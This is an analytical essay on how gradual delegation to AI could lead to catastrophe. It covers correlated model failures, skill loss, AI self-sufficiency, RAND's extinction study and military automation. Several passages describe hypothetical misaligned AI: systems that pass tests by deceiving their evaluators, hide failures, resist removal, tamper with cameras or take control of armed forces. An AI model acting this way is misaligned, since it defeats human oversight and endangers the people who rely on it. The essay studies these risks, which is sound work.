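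His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He uses them to show that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance, but he accepts that the direct effects of such revolts often didn't last. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. A future government with automated police might find a revolt even easier to suppress. But AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI, and won some.

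Jedlička somewhat overstates what the gradual scenarios omit. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might vote for laws to protect human jobs, but expect companies to lobby successfully against them. Christiano's story includes popular movements that pursue the wrong reforms. The disagreement is about whether resistance would be strong enough, which Jedlička doesn't claim to know. He thinks a failed uprising could entrench the existing order.

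The AI industry faces resistance. Voters in some US towns, for example, have opposed new data centres over concerns such as utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes are only indirect evidence about delegation, because they concern where companies build data centres, not which decisions AI makes. A hospital in a town that rejects a data centre can still use AI running in another state. Enough local bans could make computing scarcer and more expensive, which would discourage some delegation, but a grid operator replacing a control room would probably pay the higher price. Votes on whether AI may decide benefit claims or dispatch electricity would be much better evidence.

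### The missing steps, and competition

Some people in the AI safety community object instead that the gradual scenarios never set out clear steps from a world full of capable AI to one that people no longer control. AI might manage complexity and coordinate better than people do, and most people might be better off for it. Well-aligned AI systems that were good at forecasting could also warn people where a careless instruction would lead. These critics think anyone who predicts disaster should identify the factors it depends on and propose ways to measure them.

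Competition is the usual explanation for how delegation could become deep even if nobody wants it to. Firms and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut safety are an old problem with known remedies. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all raced this way because other people bore much of the cost of their accidents. The races stopped once regulation made the companies bear it. In self-driving cars, caution seems to have helped companies even with light regulation. Waymo expanded conservatively and became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries, since accidents with civilian AI mostly harm the country that allowed them, and nuclear power didn't lead to an arms race as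 nuclear weapons did.

This reply works best when harm is easy to see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. A gradual loss of human influence over institutions would be even harder to trace to one company's product, so competition remains a serious reason to expect broad delegation. It is a weaker reason to expect an AI to be given control of a national grid, because the grid operator is usually a regulated monopoly and can't lose customers to a rival that delegates more. A government might still press it to cut costs, though.

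### Sensible steps and lost skills

Delegation could also go too far without much competition, because each step might be sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before it ran a factory. Such testing should eliminate systems that take instructions absurdly literally.

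But passing the same tests would give an organisation reasons to delegate more. If an AI that needs approval to act does well for two years, letting it act unless vetoed looks reasonable, and after two more good years, so does removing the veto. An influence-seeking system would pass every test by doing its job well. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals, which nobody can do with a human fraudster. Gradual promotion is a safeguard if those examinations work, but otherwise it only delays deep delegation.

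Reversibility also depends on when people object. Narayanan warns individuals of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. A company that gives AI all its junior engineers' work could do the same to a whole profession. Jedlička thinks resistance may begin early, because people react to what they expect AI to do, but he also allows that the gradual scenarios could play out for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. By then it might be too late to undo the delegation quickly. Grid engineers can strike against automating a control room while the company still needs them, but once it has dismissed them, a government that wanted to restore manual control would first have to find people who could teach it.

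## How much must be handed over for each kind of failure

The amount of delegation that makes a catastrophe possible depends on whether the failure is a slow drift out of human control, a sudden failure shared by many systems, or the failure of a single chokepoint function.

| What it takes | Slow drift | Sudden shared failure | Chokepoint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Most of the economy and much of government | Many critical functions | One or a few chokepoint functions |
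| Depth | Little authority per system | Systems act alone, and daily life depends on them | The system acts alone and nobody could take over in time |
| Correlation | Similar incentives are enough | High, through a shared flaw, goal or trigger | Low, unless the backup runs on the same model |
| Time | Years or decades | Years to build up, then hours or days | Days or weeks once the function fails |
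| Loss of fallback capacity | Gradual, until people can't reverse the whole arrangement | In many functions together | In the function that fails |
| Likeliest catastrophe | Disempowerment | Mass casualties, collapse or disempowerment | Mass casualties in one country or region |

These entries are rough judgements, and nobody has measured any of the limits. But they explain why people can look at the same figures on AI use and disagree about the danger. If AI handled purchasing for every shop in a country but had no role in its power stations, slow drift would be well advanced, but the grid would be as safe as before.

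A defence against one failure may do little against another. A government could keep human crews in a few dozen control rooms at modest cost, but this would hardly affect slow drift. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that when one pathway is blocked, we can infer little about overall risk until someone has checked the alternative routes.

### When losing a function becomes dangerous

The fallback row matters most for the two faster failures. A simple model illustrates why, though real services fail and recover by degrees. In the model, a function becomes dangerous when restoring it by hand would take longer than society can do without it.

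Suppose a country can go three days without some service before many people start to die. If trained staff are on shift, they can restore it by hand in 12 hours. If the company that runs it has dismissed those staff and has to find and train replacements, restoration takes three weeks, which is 18 days too long. The AI is the same in both cases and fails just as often, so the difference in outcome comes from the staffing decision.

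Planners already use similar limits. The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *MTD*, defines maximum tolerable downtime as the time a process can stop without significant harm to an organisation's mission. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) applies the idea to a whole financial system, which should be able to complete critical payments on the day they fall due, even after a severe disruption. By 31 December 2026, Great Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of each region's demand within 24 hours and all demand within five days, under a duty described in NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*.

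Five days is longer than the three in the example, but most customers would have power again well before then, and crews could reconnect hospitals and water pumps first. Trained crews can also restore power much faster. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the last supplies returned after around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

Society's tolerance shrinks when shops stop taking cash or hospitals throw out their paper forms. Restoration takes longer if nobody notices the problem or if the system resists removal. Suppose engineers need two days to realise that a dispatch system is hiding its power cuts and another day to lock it out. With 12 hours of manual work, restoration then takes three and a half days, which is over the limit even with a full crew. A misaligned system can therefore be more dangerous than a broken one, whose failure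 is usually obvious.

Staff can also lose their skills while they keep their jobs. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with a skill level *H* between 0 and 1 and a share of work *D* that people delegate. Skill changes at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The part before the minus sign represents learning, which requires practice and builds on existing skill. With ε set at 0.01, people with no skill can still learn slowly. The part after it represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI outperforms them and when others are delegating.

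In simulations, people's average skill stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80 on the model's scale, but fell to 0.16 at an AI capability of 0.90. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI left them with 92% more skill than in the baseline simulation. If this is roughly right, people's ability to take over from AI could look healthy for years and then mostly disappear after a modest improvement in AI.

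The exact threshold deserves little trust, because Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate for each of four occupations or skills to a single observation, which therefore couldn't have contradicted the model. They also describe a near-total loss of skill as almost irreversible. But under their equation, if people stopped delegating completely, going from no skill to half skill would take only about twice as long as going from half skill to 90%. The main obstacle to recovery is that a country with no manual operators can't switch off the AI while new ones train.

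### Ten failures or one

Trained crews help less if every region needs them at the same time. Suppose ten grid operators each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 10<sup>-20</sup>. If all ten run the same model and their risk comes entirely from a flaw they share, that chance can approach 1%.

Even a small shared risk accounts for almost all of the chance that every operator fails together. If only a tenth of each operator's risk comes from the common flaw, all ten fail together about once in a thousand years, which is still 10<sup>17</sup> times as often as if their failures were independent. A shared trigger also makes them fail on the same day, while independent failures in one year might be months apart.

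However, sharing a model doesn't raise the average number of failures, which is one every ten years in both extreme cases. At least one operator fails in about 9.6% of years if the systems are independent, but in only 1% of years if they fully share a flaw, and then every operator fails at once. The shared arrangement looks safer almost all the time, and it gives people fewer small failures to learn from.

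In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, a paper on algorithms for decisions such as hiring and lending, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are right to distrust a quick analogy with farmers who plant a single crop. If ten operators share a model, that is worse on balance only if ten failures together do more than ten times the harm of one. For power grids they probably would, because an operator in trouble relies on its neighbours. Sharing a model across industries makes this worse, because one fault could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a small number of models already underpins applications in healthcare, finance and education.

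Real AI systems fall somewhere between independence and a fully shared flaw. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment, using AI agents in place of human programmers. The agents wrote versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran the 48 versions that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake, even though different companies' models wrote them in different programming languages.

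Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But most of that gain came from outvoting one very unreliable program. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst trios failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that the majority shares.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Using several models therefore helps, but an operator that assumes they fail independently will badly underestimate its risk.

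Adding still more models eventually stops helping. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each AI trader's behaviour into a response to mispricing and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² for one model and an average correlation ρ between models, then for *N* models its average has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the part of the variance divided by *N* but doesn't reduce ρσ². In tests of seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, ρσ² was about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. These comparisons are suggestive at best because seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs, but the result for capability fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

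In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, correlation among AI traders did no harm by itself, and prices stayed closer to their true value as AI traders replaced traders acting at random. But when every AI trader received the same false commentary, pricing errors in a market with only AI traders rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A society could therefore benefit from highly correlated AI for years until something misled all the systems in the same way. Operators might not notice, because, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns, agents that share a mistake can look reliable because they agree with one another.

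### The more AI has, the less ability it needs

An AI's ability matters a great deal when it has to take control from people, though it hardly matters in the failures described so far. How much ability it needs depends on what it controls at the start. A system that already runs factories, power stations and drones needs only enough ability to keep them, while one that starts in a laboratory with nothing has to obtain money, access and allies while everyone tries to stop it.

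An AI takeover scenario can therefore involve slower progress if it involves more delegation. In the older scenario, a system improves so quickly that nobody has time to respond, so one or two bad decisions are enough. In a gradual scenario, people have years to respond, so their failure to do so has to be explained by strong competitive pressure and a long series of decisions to keep deploying AI.

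| Story | What people decide | Pressure to keep deploying | Ability needed to take control | How well quick fixes work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system suddenly becomes superintelligent | To build it, and perhaps to release it | Hardly matters after release | Enough to win from almost nothing | No time to try them |
| Christiano's slow drift | To automate widely and neglect warning signs | Quite strong, with some pressure to fix errors | None, because no takeover happens | Moderately |
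| Critch's Production Web | To automate widely, even after small disasters | Very strong, with little pressure to fix errors | Enough to win from a strong position | Less well than in slow drift |
| Christiano's sudden failure | To automate widely, even after worsening disasters | Very strong | Enough to win once a shock has weakened society | Badly |

The ability column is the hardest to fill in. Adolf Hitler's rise suggests that modest ability is enough for someone to whom others hand power. In 1920 he was a speaker for a small party in Munich, and twenty years later he controlled much of Europe. He did this without superhuman intelligence, but a president appointed him chancellor, a parliament voted him emergency powers, and millions of officials and soldiers obeyed him. On another view, more is needed, because anyone who wants to dominate the world will meet opposition from everybody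 else and so must have a large share of its wealth, weapons or computing power.

Gradual scenarios have this lower bar, but they depend on demanding assumptions about people. Quick fixes must sometimes fail, or nothing would go badly wrong, but they can't always fail, because early accidents would then probably frighten people into stopping. The danger arises when each fix works for a while and people respond by giving the system more responsibility.

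They also need people to carry on in spite of warnings, as people have with climate change. A scientist calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and the problem is still unsolved. Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful comparison, since governments have not used them in war since 1945. The two cases differ partly in how quickly the harm arrives and who suffers it. Slow drift looks more like climate change, because the profits come early and the harm comes late and is spread widely. A control-room failure would hurt the operator's own customers within hours, so it would take much stronger pressure for anyone to risk another.

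### Why sensible choices can add up badly

People may delegate to misaligned AI even without competitive pressure. They often have good reasons to delegate to someone who doesn't share their aims, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this is rational by weighing an agent's alignment against the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach (the options it has that the person delegating lacks).

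In one example, Alice can reach three boxes, whose contents are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the bad one shut, so a box chosen at random brings her about 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and aims, but he can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, which raises his average to 1.9. Suppose Bob is a little misaligned and keeps 1 from every box for himself. Alice still gets 0.9 by delegating, which is more than she gets alone, so she should delegate. She shouldn't if Bob would keep enough to bring her average below 0.67, or if his extra boxes held disasters.

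Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational to let an agent make every possible decision only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned. If Alice is delegating to Bob and knows his beliefs and values, then whenever she prefers one action to another, Bob must prefer it too. If they ranked any two actions differently, one of the possible decisions would be a choice between just those two, and Bob would choose the wrong one. In a narrow job, that decision may never come up.

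The proof assumes that both parties reason perfectly about probabilities and always maximise what they value, which real people and AI systems don't do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this makes broad delegation even harder to justify, since opaque systems are harder to judge than transparent ones.

Societies never make this choice for everything at once, though. A grid operator decides about dispatch and a bank decides about loans. Each may be right, but the risk of each choice depends partly on what everyone else has chosen. In the earlier example, ten grid operators each have their own system and a 1% yearly risk of failure. Suppose an AI company offers them all a model that fails half as often. Each operator halves its risk by switching, and a regulator inspecting any one of them would see an improvement. But if the remaining failures come from a shared flaw, the yearly chance that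 all ten fail together rises from 10<sup>-20</sup> to as much as 0.5%.

In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed formally that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgement would, because the rule's failures are correlated (recounted in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

Fallback capacity can disappear in the same way. One operator might reasonably save money by dismissing its manual crew if it could borrow a neighbor's in an emergency. But if every operator does this, all their emergency plans rely on crews that no longer exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a gradual loss of human influence, in which an employer that automates a few jobs reduces workers' collective leverage so little that it has no reason to take the loss into account.

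Trial and error is a poor way to discover how much delegation is too much in total. A company can try an AI purchasing system for a month and drop it if it performs badly, but a country can't safely test whether it would survive losing all its power grids. Someone has to assess the whole system in advance. The Bank of England does this for finance, because resilient firms may not make a resilient system when they share vulnerabilities. As of 2024, its Financial Policy Committee had set a limit on tolerable disruption for only one vital service, payments.

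## Whether catastrophe is possible without robots or physical control

Most of the work people give to AI can be done at a computer. If a catastrophe required robots, it would probably be some way off, because no robot can yet do most of the physical jobs that people do. But digital work alone could cause a mass-casualty disaster and go a long way toward disempowering humanity, though it probably could not cause extinction.

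Digital work can be more dangerous than it sounds, because some of it controls heavy machinery. Engineers in a grid control room work at screens, operating circuit breakers that may be hundreds of kilometres away. An AI system that replaced them would control a great deal of this machinery without any robots.

### How software affects the physical world

Software already controls pumps, valves, breakers and railway signals. In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and remotely cut off power to about 225,000 customers. An AI system authorised to send the same commands would not need to break in.

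Software can also affect the world through people. A property developer can have a building demolished from her desk by signing a contract and paying an invoice. An AI system with authority to do both could have a building demolished the same way, and the demolition crew might never learn that their client was software. The crew are still a safeguard, because they would refuse to knock down a hospital full of patients, and one of them would call the police. This safeguard is weaker when a harmful project is split into many small jobs that each look ordinary, or when the instructions come from an employer or ministry that people are used to obeying.

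Steering an institution takes even less machinery, because institutions run largely on information and money. If AI systems write the briefings that ministers read, decide which firms get loans and divide up the budget, they influence what thousands of officials, builders and police officers do. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could progress far in this way while people still do all the physical work.

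### Disconnecting, rationing and improvising

The main counterargument is that people can intervene physically when systems fail. The Ukrainian companies restored power within about six hours by sending staff to the substations to close the breakers manually. In a longer failure, a government could extend the time a society can manage without a service by rationing fuel, moving patients to hospitals with generators and delivering water by lorry.

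Improvisation may not give a country enough extra time to recover. Even if rationing doubled the three-day limit in the earlier example to six days, a country that needed three weeks to find and train new staff would still be 15 days short. Improvisation helps most where recovery was already nearly fast enough. Ukraine's power companies coped because they still had people who knew how to work a substation by hand.

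An AI system is much harder to disconnect once copies have spread than when it runs in one place. Models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and Vox points out that stopping a rogue AI with copies on many servers might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers three last resorts: a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, and specialised AI tools to use against the rogue system. The first two would badly damage the services people were trying to save.

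People also have to know what to disconnect. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. The agents had taken over robots, drones, and control systems for water and power. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

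That reaction is weak evidence that such an attack could happen, because the agents' spread through the world's digital infrastructure was a premise of the scenario. It is better evidence about readiness, since participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they thought the United States had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

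Control through software is enough for an AI to cause a mass-casualty disaster if the function it controls keeps many people alive and nobody can take over in time. Robots would add other ways for things to go wrong.

### Why AI's dependence on people is only a partial protection

AI systems need people to generate their electricity, make their chips and repair the buildings that house them. A system that killed those people would soon stop running, so a system that aims to keep running and understands its situation has a strong reason to leave them alive.

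An accident involves no such reasoning. A dispatch system trained on mild winters might black out the whole country in a severe one, including its own data centre, and as many people would freeze as in a deliberate blackout. RAND expects AI misbehaviour, from minor mistakes to incidents that cause physical damage or disruption, to become a routine risk for businesses and governments.

An AI system also needs much less capability to cause an accident than to take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system that blacks out a country by mistake needs none of these skills if the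 grid operator has already given it access.

An AI system's dependence on people gives limited protection, even if the system aims to survive, because it needs only some of them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guesses that sustaining the AI systems of 2026 takes tens of millions of people, which is around 1% of humanity or less. The real number may be much larger, since those workers need food, medicine and spare parts that other people make. Even so, a system that depends on people has a reason to keep a workforce, but a much weaker reason to keep everyone else alive or to let the workforce vote.

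### RAND's study of extinction

Extinction is much harder to cause, and RAND examined it in the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

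The RAND study covers three threats that people commonly regard as existential. The table's conclusions come from Vermeer's article and the passages of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Threat | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely dispersed, even for the world's 12,000-plus warheads |
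| Engineered pandemics | Possible, but the team couldn't tell whether it was likely | Isolated communities would survive unless something reached them too |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make potent greenhouse gases on an industrial scale without being noticed |

Extinction would be hard to cause because even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. In each scenario, an AI would therefore need to keep working after society had collapsed, to deal with the survivors.

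From this the team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it did four things: aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding its actions, and keep operating without human maintainers. They also concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though they thought someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution and prefers measures that would also help against other dangers, such as better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons.

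If RAND is right, proxy drift and shared malfunctions could kill a great many people but would not by themselves kill everyone. Anyone who argues that delegation leads to extinction would then have to assume an AI system that pursues extinction, perhaps because living people threaten its other goals.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that it sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers could think of. This is fair, although an unspecified fourth method can't be assessed. The group's better argument is that conquerors rarely kill everyone they conquer. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI could similarly take control first, hiring people for any physical work,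 and then cause extinction by any means and at any speed it chose.

This lowers the threshold for losing control. But the example involves a great deal of physical force, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities. An AI without robots would need human soldiers to supply that force. It would still depend on human maintainers after it had won, and could not safely kill the last of them until it had replaced them.

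### How long AI will need people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone for this replacement, a self-sufficient AI population. The population includes the AI systems and the chips, power stations, mines, factories and robots that sustain them. It is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

If people still built and maintained the power stations, even very capable AI systems might struggle to keep the electricity on after those people died. Self-sufficiency therefore depends partly on delegation, and people would have to hand over the physical work of an entire supply chain. Cotra expects them to do so quickly once AI can handle every part of its own production. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate because it will be faster and cheaper, and that regulation and habit will delay them by no more than a couple of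 years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee mainly disagree about what holds robots back. Thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist but are not very useful, so Cotra suspects the problem is mostly their control software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He also stresses that working machines take a long time to become common. He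 saw delivery robots running well on a university campus six years earlier and expected them to spread everywhere, but they haven't.

Repair costs can determine whether a robot is worth buying. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. Such a robot does $5,040 of work a week. If it has to go back to the factory every week because of a worn-out elbow motor, as in an example of Lee's, and each repair costs more than $5,040, it never pays for itself.

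Lee's other doubt concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories, where the profits would be large, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers they rely on.

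Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sees hardware as less of an obstacle. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and can therefore operate robots. He then uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy without workers could grow. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, its output could double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years.

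The start would be slower, because the machines needed to build other machines are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Binder argues persuasively that production could still grow substantially if some jobs resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour.

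That reply works for growth but not for self-sufficiency. An economy that needs people for 5% of its tasks can become enormous, but it stops if those people die. Lee thinks companies will keep needing people for some tasks for a long time, because a cheap specialised robot with a human helper usually beats a humanoid one. His example is a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for the 1% of the job that the machines can't do. He thinks such jobs require far more than a few thousand people worldwide.

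The number of people AI needs matters because it could fall a long way before reaching zero. Cotra points out that if AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it could rely on a small group who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs each year. She also allows for a route without robots, in which very capable AI directs laboratory work towards tiny self-replicating machines. Lee thinks this route might take decades of research.

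### Robots in 2026

Millions of robots are in use worldwide, including drones, autonomous cars and machines in homes and businesses, according to *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). Most are specialised. Humanoid robots are still rare but getting cheap. Cotra puts production at perhaps 10,000 a year. Binder gives the price of the child-sized G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, as around $13,500, and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-size model. The best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is impressive progress in general-purpose control but still a long way from being able to repair a power station.

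Vermeer and colleagues worry about what could happen once such machines are common. A robot whose owner had delegated only shelf-stacking to it could do other things after a malicious software update, and an attacker who found a flaw shared by a million robots could use them all. Vermeer and colleagues therefore recommend designing robots for specialised jobs and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. A warehouse arm bolted to the floor, for example, can't do much harm outside the warehouse, whoever controls it.

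They also say that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people left to mend the damage after an attack using robots.

### The robot armies in Christiano's stories

Disempowerment could begin much earlier than self-sufficiency. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and as long as the soldiers and repair crews were human, they could refuse.

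In the comments under *What failure looks like* in 2019, the researcher Carl Shulman said the wording misled readers into believing that no robot armies took over the world in Christiano's stories. He cited a journalist's summary that had described the slow story as one of human irrelevance. Shulman thought the stories had to involve robot armies, because by that stage all effective armies would be robotic, and misaligned systems would end up controlling them.

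Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of his story of sudden failure, and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. But he expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. Emphasising the army might also make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thought they would only buy time. Shulman accepted that AI might act earlier and by other means, but maintained that every route ended with AI controlling the means of coercive force, and that readers should be told so.

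Christiano and Shulman differed more over the slower scenario. Christiano didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern in that case. He expected developers to build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions whose results look acceptable to people on video. He thought the main trouble would come from facts too complicated for people to understand. Shulman objected that Christiano had already described how an AI could tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that a weaker AI could probably spot the early signs of tampering, so the most likely failures were ones in which people had fixed the obvious problems. He still expected a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year, because he thought technology would be advancing extremely fast by then.

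Shulman doubted that the middle stage would last. He thought people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to improve alignment and undo the damage, or lose the power to do that and then lose nearly everything. He could imagine a mixed outcome in which AI took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control.

Shulman is right that permanent disempowerment has to be enforced. Human police and soldiers could do that for a time, as they have for many unpopular governments, but they have also changed sides. Cotra describes a much later stage in which every country relies on a fully automated military and AI could easily take over. The time between people losing influence over decisions and losing the physical means to win it back depends largely on progress in robotics. Christiano's guess implies a gap of about a year, Binder's model implies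 at least several years even after AI can do all cognitive work, and Lee's forecast implies that it could be decades.

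## Whether military automation is the shortest route

Shulman argued that every route to permanent disempowerment ends with control of coercive force. If so, automating the armed forces looks like a shortcut, because people could hand over that control while still running their own supermarkets and benefit offices. This suggests that a given amount of delegation could do the most harm in the armed forces.

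The claim is right about what armed forces control, but less convincing about how little delegation would be enough. A wrong strike falls far short of a catastrophe, and officers still make most decisions about force, at least formally.

### Why armed forces look like a shortcut

A power grid failure usually takes days to kill people, so a short outage is tolerable, but a mistaken decision to fire a weapon kills people without that delay. Armed forces are also a government's last resort for taking back any other function, so a government that lost control of its army would have no force left to recover the others.

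Military work rewards speed. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American military staffs follow a 200-year-old model that is too slow for a world of AI agents, and that the US needs smaller staffs using AI to stay ahead of China. China's planners can make the same argument about the United States, so each side's progress gives the other a reason to hurry. In Ukraine, jamming has added a physical reason to delegate. It cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to a target the pilot has chosen, and nobody can veto the attack once the link is lost.

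Rivalry also removes the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on for civilian industry, where regulators made companies pay for their accidents. No regulator has authority over states, the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and the victims of an unsafe weapon are often foreigners.

Secrecy makes it hard to measure how much armed forces have delegated to AI. In March 2026 CBS News reported that an internal Pentagon memo suggested Anthropic's AI might be in use in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. That could mean summarising maintenance records, or it could mean interpreting warnings of an attack, which would involve far more delegation.

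Armed forces also have unusual reasons to be cautious about automation. Commanders want weapons that obey them, and a faulty weapon can kill their own troops. Soldiers train to fight when their networks are jammed, which should preserve manual skills that a bank would let lapse. Large military software projects are also slow. In April 2025 a US government watchdog found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for connecting sensors and commanders across the services.

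### What AI decides in the American armed forces

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person is responsible for checking the label. When the user picks a target, an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result. Language models answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action.

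Maven formally only advises the people who make decisions, but its advice determines what they look at. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so officers can check the yellow boxes but not everything the software left unmarked.

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The number of users is weak evidence of how deeply they rely on Maven, since a user may only be reading a map.

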